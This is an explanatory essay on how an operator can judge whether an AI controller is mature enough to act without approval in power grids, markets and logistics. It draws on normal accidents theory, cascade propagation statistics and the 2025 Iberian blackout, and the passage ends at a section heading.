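# How to judge when an AI system is ready to act in tightly coupled infrastructure

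## What it means for an AI system to act in coupled infrastructure

Operators of power grids, securities markets and logistics networks now have to decide whether an AI system may act on the network without a person approving each action. Typically, a vendor or an in-house team offers a system that has performed well in tests, and someone responsible for the network must decide whether to let it act, let it only advise, or not use it. Good test results are not enough to decide this, because the harm from the system's errors depends partly on how often it makes them and partly on how far the network spreads them.

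Infrastructure is *tightly coupled* when its parts depend on each other with so little slack that a change in one quickly affects others. A transmission grid, for example, carries bulk power between regions at high voltage. When one of its lines disconnects, the power it carried shifts almost at once onto the remaining lines. If one of those overloads and disconnects too, this starts a *cascade*, a chain of failures in which each helps cause the next. A warehouse with three days of stock has more slack than a grid, so someone there may have time to notice a bad order and cancel it.

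*Autonomy* is the set of decisions a system is permitted to make without a person's approval. The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions and limits within which the system may act, for instance only on certain lines and never during a storm. *Maturity* is the degree to which evidence supports letting a given AI system take given actions in a given setting, so any claim that a system is mature must specify the actions and the setting. Two good years on a rural distribution network, the lower-voltage grid that supplies homes and businesses, would be much stronger evidence of maturity on that network than on a transmission grid.

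### The example controller

In a hypothetical example, a regional transmission operator is considering an AI controller that would issue 200 instructions a day. Some would be for redispatch, which means lowering output at one power station and raising it at another so that an overloaded line carries less current. The rest would keep voltage within a set band everywhere on the grid. For these, the controller might change a generator's voltage setting or switch equipment that raises or lowers the voltage nearby. Human dispatchers make these decisions today. The controller has done well in tests, and its vendor proposes letting it send instructions directly.

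Two hundred a day averages one about every seven minutes, but they would cluster when the grid is under strain and dispatchers have the least time to check them.

The volume also changes what counts as a good score. OATI, which sells software to grid operators, reports an industry specialist's remark that 99% accuracy is a triumph in targeted marketing but a catastrophic failure rate in power system operations. At 200 instructions a day, 99% accuracy means two wrong instructions a day, or 730 a year. Most of them would probably only waste money, but the operator cannot tell from the score which ones would do worse.

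### What a system can do and what it may do

Researchers often use "autonomy" to mean a capability rather than a permission. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, treats it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. An operator cannot grant or withdraw that capacity by changing a rule.

An AI system's capability does not determine how much it is permitted to do. A controller that could run a whole region may have permission only to make suggestions. A protective relay can only disconnect a line when it detects a fault, but it has full permission to do so because engineers understand that function thoroughly.

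Retail brokers made the same distinction in 2026 when they let AI agents trade in customers' accounts. According to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, none of the launches it reviewed lets an agent deposit, withdraw or move client money, and the safeguards include access keys with restricted scope and dedicated accounts. A model that can place an order could presumably request a withdrawal, but it has no key that permits one. The equivalent for the example controller would be a link to the control system that accepts redispatch and voltage instructions and rejects everything else.

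### Three kinds of system

*Forecasting and advisory models* produce information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, described two of its own tools. One forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects unusual price spikes. An error in such a model normally reaches the network through a person who relies on it. That person may catch the error, but not if the forecast feeds straight into automatic scheduling software, so an operator has to trace where the output goes before calling a model advisory.

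*Narrow learned controllers* choose from a short, fixed list of commands, which makes them easier to test and confine. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. They are weakest in grid conditions that their training did not cover. The example controller is of this kind.

*AI agents* are AI systems, often built on a large language model (LLM), that act through tools as well as giving answers. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes them in *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) as LLMs with access to external tools, such as the ability to run code, use the internet or perform trades. The definition is not settled. Lassiter and Bent note that OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. An agent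 can combine its tools in sequences that nobody listed beforehand, which matters to an operator because it makes the set of possible actions much harder to test.

In August 2025, ERCOT's reasons for caution about LLMs in power systems included scarce training data from the field, missing safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles. It saw them as promising supportive tools under expert oversight. Models have improved a great deal since then, but some of the same problems remained a year later. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* summarises a 2026 engineering conference panel at which a researcher from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory reported that LLMs still invent categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions.

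### What AI does in grid control rooms

Most AI in grid operations advises human staff. The California Independent System Operator uses LLM agents in production to screen outage requests, in which companies ask to take a power line or power station out of service. According to Khuhro, it receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night the agents analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies for the reviewers, who make the final decisions.

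The time figures come from the seller, since Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system. The operator's own staff confirm the division of authority. During the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that operators would keep the final decision and that the AI's suggestions would "remain advisory".

In March, EPRI (2026), an electricity research institute, presented two tools, neither of which operates equipment on the live grid. One answers plain-English questions about alarms and, in its latest version, suggests basic actions. The other drafts a plan for a grid study and runs the simulations after an engineer approves the plan.

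In Jiaxing, a city in China's Zhejiang province, a system called Qihang helps human dispatchers handle faults on the distribution network. A dispatcher there told China Daily (2025) that a pilot had cut the time to retrieve information by 30% and raised efficiency in critical operations by more than 40%.

In Xinchang County, Zhejiang, an AI system acts on the power grid. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a dispatch agent that the grid company trained by reinforcement learning. On 12 June 2026, solar output surged and power began to flow backwards through the local network. The agent ended the reverse flow by issuing commands to halt hydropower units and changing the operation mode of two 35-kilovolt lines and three 10-kilovolt lines.

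This is the closest real counterpart to the example controller, but it covers only one county on a distribution grid, where a mistake would normally affect fewer customers than one on a transmission grid. The published results are also unsuited to judging autonomy. Xinhua reports 97.2% accuracy in forecasting solar output and a rise of about 32% in local consumption of renewable energy over a year, some of which may have other causes. It doesn't report how many commands the system issued, how many were wrong, or how often a dispatcher stepped in.

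Xinchang is also unusual within China. One specialist told Dialogue Earth that Chinese grids use AI mostly to assist decisions, and that a key obstacle is legislation that does not assign responsibility for a tool's errors. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, describes a similar pattern among utilities more widely, with fast adoption in forecasting and planning and little in real-time autonomous control.

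### What AI does in markets and logistics

At first glance, AI in trading seems to operate under human supervision. FMSB, a standards body whose members are firms in wholesale markets, concluded in February 2026 that market-facing AI does not currently operate autonomously and is part of trading systems that people supervise. ESMA's survey of EU firms from the third quarter of 2025 is consistent with that conclusion. The firms reported 836 uses of AI, nearly half of them still in development. Only ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Firms classed 5% of all uses, and 10% of those involving agents, as having the human "out of the loop".

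ESMA's survey may miss much of what the largest trading firms do, because Portuguese and Maltese firms supplied more than two-fifths of the responses and a third of respondents had ten staff or fewer. FMSB's wording also obscures a difference between markets and grids. Trading programs have sent orders without individual approval for decades, within limits that people set and monitor. If an AI model sets a price inside such a program, its output can become an offer in the market before anyone reviews it. FMSB calls this supervised, but a grid operator who let a controller send instructions on the same terms would say the controller was acting.

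The retail side has moved faster. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reports that at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with FMSB's review, which covered wholesale markets and, according to Lambert's *AI in Markets* (2026), excluded generative AI. By June, regulators had written no rules specifically for these agents. That month, after the agents had begun to trade, Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of the US Congress, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission whether it had required guardrails on the agents' operating envelope, such as limits on funding or position size.

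The evidence for logistics is thinner and doesn't support an estimate of how much AI acts in freight or warehouse networks. A case from air transport does show a problem that any operator using AI will face, which is working out whether the AI caused a failure. In November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration announced the nationwide expansion of SMART, a system for planning air traffic. Days later the agency had to halt flights across the country, and suspicion fell on AI. *AI Is the Punching Bag. Accountability Is the Point* (Smith, 2026) recounts the agency's preliminary explanation, which was that excessive network traffic had destabilised telecommunications equipment. Operators can determine whether an AI system was responsible for a failure only if they have records of what it did.

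### The model, the installation and the organisation

An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not establish afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's estimate, and nobody has counted, but an AI system's behaviour is difficult to reconstruct. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) points out that this behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on a model that may give different outputs for the same input. A company that keeps only the output has lost most of what it would need to explain a wrong instruction. Regulators are at an even earlier stage. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's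 *AI in the Power Sector*.

The complaint is about the companies, and better models would not resolve it. The model, the installation around it and the organisation that runs both must each be mature, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. The example controller's test results are evidence about the model. The installation includes the measurements that feed the model, the software that turns its output into a command, and the *fallback*, the simpler control, human or automatic, that takes over when the AI system stops or someone stops it. A model that scores well on clean data may receive readings that are ten minutes old. The Pacific Northwest panellist in Khuhro's account warned that stale data can lead to invalid answers and potentially cascading failures.

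An organisation is mature enough to let an AI system control coupled infrastructure if its dispatchers know when to override the system and can still do its work themselves, and if its engineers can establish the next day why it issued a particular instruction. A vendor cannot supply these abilities, though it can supply the model and much of the installation.

### Where guidance comes from

Three bodies of work help with different parts of the decision. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in the 1980s, helps an operator judge the stakes on a network before looking at any particular AI system. It holds that some serious accidents are unavoidable in networks that combine tight coupling with *interactive complexity*, the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Readiness scales record how far developers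 have built and demonstrated a technology, which gives buyer and vendor a shared way to describe progress. Proposals for staged autonomy would have the operator widen an AI system's permission to act in steps as evidence comes in. An operator who has only a readiness score for the example controller knows that it has worked somewhere, but still has to find out what a single wrong instruction could set off on the operator's own grid.

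## Judging how tightly coupled the system is

Charles Perrow developed normal accidents theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, and he meant it for any hazardous system that people design and run. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia summary of the theory, starts from the premise that equipment, procedures and operators all fail at times. Designers therefore add backups, buffers and alarms. Occasionally two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way nobody foresaw and get past those safeguards. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it follows from the way the system is built, even if it happens very rarely.

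### Complexity and coupling

Perrow treats interactive complexity and tight coupling as separate properties. In a complex system, one component may serve several subsystems, unrelated parts may sit side by side, and operators often have to infer the system's state from indirect readings. He calls the opposite kind of system "linear". On an assembly line, for example, a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

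In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps must come in a fixed order, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. When something breaks, people have only the substitutes and buffers that designers built in beforehand, whereas in a loosely coupled system they can often improvise a substitute.

Perrow charted industries by the two properties. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Dams are tightly coupled but linear, so engineers can understand a failure even when they cannot stop it. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent teacher or withdraw a bad decision. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled. Perrow put power grids in the tightly coupled half, and he later suggested adding global financial markets to the risky systems.

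Perrow also separated two kinds of accident. Ohio University's *Book Review* of his 1984 book explains that in a *component failure accident*, one or more parts fail in a sequence that designers anticipated. In a *system accident*, his other name for a normal accident, several failures interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. System accidents are much rarer. Of roughly 3,000 event reports a year from US nuclear plants, Perrow estimated that about 10% described accidents and that 5% to 10% of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year.

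The example controller could contribute to either kind of accident. If it lowered output at the wrong power station and overloaded a line, that would be a component failure accident, since engineers know that sequence and can simulate it. A system accident might start with the controller giving an instruction that was right according to its readings, but one reading was stale, a nearby line was out for maintenance and a relay still had last year's setting.

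### What happened at Three Mile Island

The accident began when pumps in the plant's secondary cooling circuit stopped, probably because of a small water leak elsewhere. Emergency pumps started, but two valves that staff had left closed after maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The control room light showed the valve as closed because it registered only the signal telling the valve to close. According to Ohio University's review, all of this took thirteen seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about a third of the coolant.

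The operators then made things worse by following their training. Pumps were forcing emergency water into the reactor, but the operators cut back the flow because a gauge suggested that a connected tank was about to overfill, which could have burst pipes. No instrument directly measured the water level in the core, so they did not know that it was running dry, and more than half of the core melted.

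Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve in 1977. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* describes how an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo about it, which colleagues passed around for months without warning other plants. Each plant was tightly coupled inside but only loosely connected to the rest of the industry, and Perrow concluded that "loose coupling muffles warnings". A grid operator who buys a controller that other grids already use could likewise be unaware of a *near miss* (an event that could have caused harm but did not) on one of those grids.

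### Who should decide, and what safety devices add

Perrow thought that tightly coupled systems need centralised control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs decentralised control too, because only people close to the equipment can make sense of small failures that interact in unexpected ways. He thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to have both, and he found no clear solution short of massive redesign.

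An AI controller can see the whole grid and act in seconds, which meets the need for centralised control but not the need for local control. Perrow wanted local control because someone has to interpret situations that nobody planned for, and learned controllers are weakest at this.

Perrow was also sceptical of adding safeguards, because each one is another part that can fail and can interact with the others. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as another example, because tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. An operator who adds a second AI model to check the first should ask what the two have in common. If both read the same faulty measurement, the second may approve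 the first one's mistake, and dispatchers may trust the result more than they should.

Perrow based his policy advice on how catastrophic an accident could be and how much the alternatives would cost. He would abandon technologies with great catastrophic potential and cheap alternatives, and he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in that group. He would restrict some marine transport and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

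### The reply from high-reliability research

Other researchers asked why some hazardous organisations have so few accidents. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts dates the work to the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, where Karl Weick soon joined her, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin. They studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, such as air traffic control, aircraft carriers and electricity grid management.

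Aircraft carriers offer a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, later attributed this kind of performance to "collective mindfulness", a set of habits such as paying close attention to small failures and deferring to the people with the most experience of the problem.

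Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested both theories against the record of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. According to Perrow, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan added two reasons to expect accidents: people have limited capacity to reason about so much uncertainty, and groups within an organisation protect their own interests. As a result, training was ineffective, and the organisations often failed to learn from accidents.

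Perrow was not a neutral judge of that contest. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that because no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, the same near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. Sagan's evidence leaves open how likely a catastrophe was, but it counts against assuming that an organisation will learn from its near misses simply because it records them. An operator who plans to widen a controller's permission based on such records needs to show that somebody acts on them.

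### Leveson's criticism of both sides

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the two camps argued past each other because neither defined its terms. Perrow gave examples and a long list of features, but an engineer would want to know whether he meant coupling in time, data, control or physical structure. He also classified whole industries, even though designs within an industry differ. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems complex and tightly coupled because they had accidents, and wrote that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity".

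Her group also argues, less convincingly, that the chart fails because aircraft have a good safety record while mines, refineries and chemical plants have bad ones. But Perrow was predicting system accidents, and he attributed most deaths in mining to ordinary component failures. He also classed chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled. He cites some evidence for his theory, a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants.

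The point about design holds up better, and Perrow's own account of Three Mile Island supports it. The steam generators in that type of reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two rival designs. All were nuclear plants, but operators of the slower ones had perhaps ten times as long to work out what was wrong.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that air traffic control, one of the high-reliability cases, is safe because its designers decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. If they are right, its safety record supports Perrow. The argument is harder to extend to electricity grids, because operators cannot separate power flows the way controllers separate aircraft.

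The high-reliability researchers also described organisations that understood almost every technical aspect of their work and whose technology changed slowly. A grid operator installing a learned controller has neither advantage. Good habits among dispatchers would still help, but the aircraft carriers' safety record is poor evidence that those habits would be enough.

### How researchers have applied the theory to AI

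Maas applied normal accidents theory to AI governance in 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy built on that work and argued that the current approach to AI would eventually lead to a normal accident. They judged AI models to be highly complex already, because nobody can fully interpret what happens inside them, but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. Their judgment about coupling is now out of date, because brokers have connected AI agents to live trading accounts.

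They added two properties to Perrow's pair. *Availability* means that almost anyone can obtain and deploy a model, which is not true of a reactor. *Incompleteness* means that a model works only up to some level of performance and may do worse on unfamiliar data. They also noted that a faster system with the same error rate makes more errors in the same time. As a remedy for tight coupling, they suggested a confirmation screen, which requires a person to approve an action before the system carries it out. On a grid, this would help only if the dispatcher had time to think before answering.

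In March 2026, Sharma and Pursiainen used the theory in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* to argue for limits on AI in critical infrastructure. They warn that an initial AI failure can spread far beyond its origin, particularly through electricity and communications networks. But they would accept full automation for tasks such as balancing load within milliseconds, where people are too slow to act, provided that the design itself keeps the system safe. Tight coupling can therefore be a reason to automate a task, despite the risks it creates.

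These applications use the term loosely. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow said it was not truly a system accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. Sharma and Pursiainen use "normal accidents" for small disruptions that spread into large outages, which includes many cascades that engineers already understand.

The difference matters because calling a failure "normal" can excuse it. *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, describes a Patriot missile battery that failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. The software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they did not prioritize it because they doubted anyone would run the computer for so long. The system was complex and tightly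 coupled, yet the accident was preventable. An operator should expect many AI failures to be like this, and should not let a vendor describe a known defect as an unavoidable property of complex systems.

### Does the theory rule out a mature AI system?

One could read Perrow as proving that no AI system can ever be ready for a transmission grid, because if accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, no amount of testing can make the AI safe.

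This argument is too broad, because it also applies to the grid without the controller. Human dispatchers, relays and existing software can already interact in ways that nobody foresaw. The operator needs to know whether the controller would make such accidents more likely or more severe. It could reduce the risk by spotting an overload sooner than a person would, or increase it by adding interactions that nobody has seen before. A note titled *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* makes a related objection, that complexity and coupling are standing conditions and an accident also needs an event to start it. The example controller would add 200 events a day that could start an accident, though dispatchers already produce similar ones.

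Perrow also thought the conditions could change. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) proposed dividing such systems into units joined by monitored links, and accepted that this would make them somewhat less efficient. He was impressed by how little disruption the Y2K computer bug caused. Cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed in places, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

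The theory does support a narrower conclusion, that an assessor cannot judge maturity from the component alone. Leveson and colleagues illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Engineers expected its legs to produce a brief false signal when they unfolded, and they did. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though every part had worked correctly. Similarly, a controller could pass every accuracy test and still cause a blackout in combination with relays that were also working properly.

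Perrow's two policy questions give some guidance on how cautious to be. A regional blackout can kill people, but it does not contaminate land for generations, so his case for abandoning nuclear power does not carry over directly. However, an alternative to the controller is readily available, because dispatchers already do the work. That suggests restricting the controller at first. The answer would change if the grid became too fast or too complicated for dispatchers to run alone, because relying on them would then carry its own safety risk.

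### Five questions for an assessor

An assessor can turn Perrow's features into questions with specific answers. The first four questions below come fairly directly from his lists. The last develops his remark that a university can retract a mistaken decision. The table gives typical answers, which may differ for a particular network.

| Question | Transmission grid | Stock exchange | Warehouse network |
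|---|---|---|---|
| **Slack:** how much can go wrong before service suffers? | Reserve power and spare line capacity, often thinnest at peak demand | Other traders' orders, which can disappear when prices fall quickly | Often days of stock |
| **Substitutes:** what can take over, and did someone have to plan it? | Only lines and power stations that are already connected | Other venues for many shares, but few for some contracts | Other depots, hauliers and suppliers, sometimes found the same day |
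| **Time to respond:** how long from a wrong action to serious harm? | Seconds to minutes | Milliseconds to minutes | Hours to days |
| **Hidden links:** what do apparently separate parts share? | Weather, fuel supply, measurements and relay settings | Investors, loans secured on the same shares, and similar trading programs | A supplier, a port or one stock-control program |
| **Reversibility:** can someone undo the action, and is stopping safe? | Often yes for one instruction, but restoring power after a blackout can take days | The exchange can halt trading and cancel some mistaken trades | Staff can cancel an order before dispatch, or recall goods at a cost |

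The exchange moves faster than the grid, but trading can be halted. Although a halt is costly and leaves some investors exposed, it gives people time to find out what happened. The grid can't be paused this way, because customers keep drawing power while the operator investigates. Switching off a trading program may therefore be a reasonable first response to strange behaviour, but if the example controller were switched off while a line was overloaded, someone else would have to relieve the line.

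This also limits what an operator can learn from the aircraft carriers. Leveson and colleagues note that a junior sailor could safely have the authority to abort a landing because aborting nearly always led to a safe state. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing can come too close to another plane taking off. Disconnecting equipment on a stressed grid is more like the airport case, because the power it carried shifts to other equipment and can overload it.

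Hidden links can make even a warehouse network tightly coupled, although it looks the most forgiving on the other questions. In March 2000 a fire at a semiconductor plant in New Mexico left the telecoms company Ericsson short of millions of chips for a new phone. *Understanding and Managing Complexity Risk* attributes Ericsson's eventual exit from the market to its failure to recognise that plant as a bottleneck. Ericsson had time to respond, but no ready substitute. An AI system that places purchase orders could create the same weakness by gradually shifting business to the cheapest supplier, even if each order looked sensible.

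For that reason the assessor should answer the questions again once the AI system is in service. Operators usually buy such a system to improve efficiency, and greater efficiency often makes coupling tighter. If the example controller lets lines run closer to their limits, it uses up slack that dispatchers once relied on.

The answers can also differ between two instructions from the same controller. Suppose dispatchers need eight minutes to notice a wrong instruction, understand it and reverse it. A wrong redispatch instruction might leave 20 minutes before a line overheats and disconnects, because power stations take time to change their output. A wrong voltage instruction on a stressed part of the grid might leave 90 seconds. Dispatchers could reverse the first in time but not the second, and a single rating for the whole grid would hide this difference. The assessor should therefore rate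 each type of action separately, under the worst conditions in which the controller may take it, and assume that any possible link nobody has checked is real. To estimate how far a failure would then spread, the assessor needs numbers from the operator's own outage records.

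## Measuring how far one failure spreads

Power engineers measure the spread of failures with the *propagation rate*, λ (lambda), the average number of further failures that each failure in a cascade directly causes. *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure* (Dobson, Wierzbicki, Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2006) proposed a way to estimate λ and tested it on simulated blackouts. Dobson and others then applied similar methods to the outage records that grid companies already keep.

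### The branching model

The group treats a cascade as a *branching process*, a model also used for family trees and epidemics. A cascade begins with one or more outages. Each produces a random number of further outages, λ on average, and each of those does the same. The cascade ends when a round of outages produces no more.

If λ is 0.4, ten initial outages lead on average to four more, those four lead to 1.6 more, and so on. The expected total for each initial outage is 1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − λ) as long as λ is below 1. This is about 1.7 outages when λ is 0.4, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9, so a small rise in λ does much more harm on a grid where λ is already high.

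The formula no longer applies at 1 or above. Each outage then causes at least one more on average, and a cascade can continue until little equipment is left to fail. *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure with Data from a Simulation* (Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki, 2010) used an estimator that allows for the finite amount of equipment.

### Estimating λ from outage records

In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, Ren and Dobson (2008) grouped outages by timing alone. They put outages more than an hour apart into separate cascades, because operators usually finish responding within an hour. Within a cascade, they started a new stage after any gap of more than a minute, because automatic equipment usually finishes acting within a minute. They then divided the number of outages after the first stage by the total number of outages.

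Their records covered about nine years on a grid of roughly 200 lines. Of 396 outages, 296 were initial and 100 came later, so λ was about 0.25. *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) covers 8,864 outages over ten years at a North American utility. Of these, 2,610 came after the initial stage, which gives a λ of 0.29 and a total of about 1.4 outages for each initial one.

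The way λ rises as a cascade continues matters more to an assessor than those averages. In the larger set of records, λ was 0.18 between the initial outages and the next stage, then rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 before levelling off at around 0.75. Most cascades stop early, so the early stages dominate the average. Once a cascade has reached its later stages, each outage leads on average to about three more.

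One likely reason is that each lost line weakens the grid. But sorting outages by timing also groups the lines lost in a single storm into one cascade, so part of the measured spread is probably due to shared weather. Dobson and Carreras ignored the recorded causes of outages in this first analysis. An operator with its own records could separate out the storm outages and see how much of λ remains.

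### When fewer errors lead to more outages

Suppose the grid in the running example has ten initial outages a year and a λ of 0.4. The AI controller spots overloads sooner than dispatchers and halves the initial outages to five. But it also runs lines closer to their limits, so when a line disconnects, its neighbours have less room for the extra power, and λ rises to 0.8. These numbers are illustrative.

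The operator should expect 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 16.7, outages a year without the controller and 5/(1 − 0.8), or 25, with it. Although the controller halves the number of initial failures, it increases the total by half. It would reduce the total only if λ with the controller were below 0.7.

A lower error rate alone therefore does not show that a system is safer. A vendor can honestly report the fall from ten to five and still be offering a controller that makes the grid worse. The assumed rise in λ is large compared with the published averages, but Dobson and Carreras measured values close to 0.8 in the later stages of real cascades.

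### Why averages mislead

In the records that Dobson and Carreras used, the average cascade involved 1.7 line outages, but the longest involved at least 110. The probability of a cascade fell roughly in proportion to its size raised to the power of −2.8, so a cascade twice as large was about one-seventh as likely. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when extreme events remain this likely, whereas on a bell curve they soon become practically impossible.

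This pattern arises because earlier outages make later ones more likely. Independent outages could not produce it, according to Ren and Dobson. Some cascades also start with several lines going out at once. When a fault hits a busbar, the conductor where several lines meet, relays disconnect all of those lines.

*Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) gives a similar exponent of 2.56 for the number of lines lost in a cascade. A distribution with that exponent has a finite average but an infinite variance. A real grid has a limited number of lines, so its variance is finite, but a single large cascade can still outweigh years of ordinary outages. An average taken from a few quiet years may therefore be far too low.

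*The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) reports a much steeper exponent, 4.09, for lines that protective equipment disconnects almost simultaneously. Large groups of outages are much rarer on that time scale. This suggests that most of the largest line cascades build up over the following minutes, when dispatchers may still be able to intervene.

In the running example, the expected total number of outages rises by only half, but cascades of more than ten outages become more than 20 times as frequent. In the branching model, the probability that one initial outage leads to exactly *r* outages in total is (*r*λ)^(*r*−1) × e^(−*r*λ) / *r*!. About one initial outage in 400 grows to more than ten when λ is 0.4, and about one in nine does when λ is 0.8. Allowing for the fall in initial outages, the operator would go from one such cascade in about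 40 years to one every two years.

### What the N−1 rule guarantees

Grid operators already limit cascades with the *N−1 rule*, which requires that a grid be able to lose any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator, and keep everything else within its limits. Control rooms check this with software that simulates the possible losses one at a time. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such tools typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers them, and that rapid switching can outpace them. When the grid is under strain, several of the example controller's instructions could take effect between two checks.

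If the software's model of the grid is accurate, the rule protects against any single loss on its list, but not against two nearly simultaneous losses or a further loss before operators have readjusted the grid. This may partly explain why λ is low at the start of a cascade and much higher later. A wrong instruction may also be missing from the list, because changing a generator's voltage setting does not remove any equipment.

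The usual check can also miss voltage problems. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, point out that it examines voltages on the transmission network after they have settled. But a power plant's protective relay responds to the voltage inside the plant's own network, which can cross the relay's limit while the transmission voltage still looks acceptable.

### The Iberian blackout

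On 28 April 2025, a cascading failure blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal. According to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), the regional centres that coordinate Europe's grid operators had found no N−1 violations when they planned for that day. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by two members from operators the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

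The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that supplying reactive power raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltage tends to rise then.

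In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, which included cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines within Spain. This stopped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

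ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describe the sequence of events that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
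| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid, and automatic systems begin cutting off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

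Only 24 seconds passed between the Granada disconnection and the loss of the alternating-current lines to France, but restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. In the running example, dispatchers need eight minutes to notice and reverse a wrong instruction.

### How protective disconnections fed the collapse

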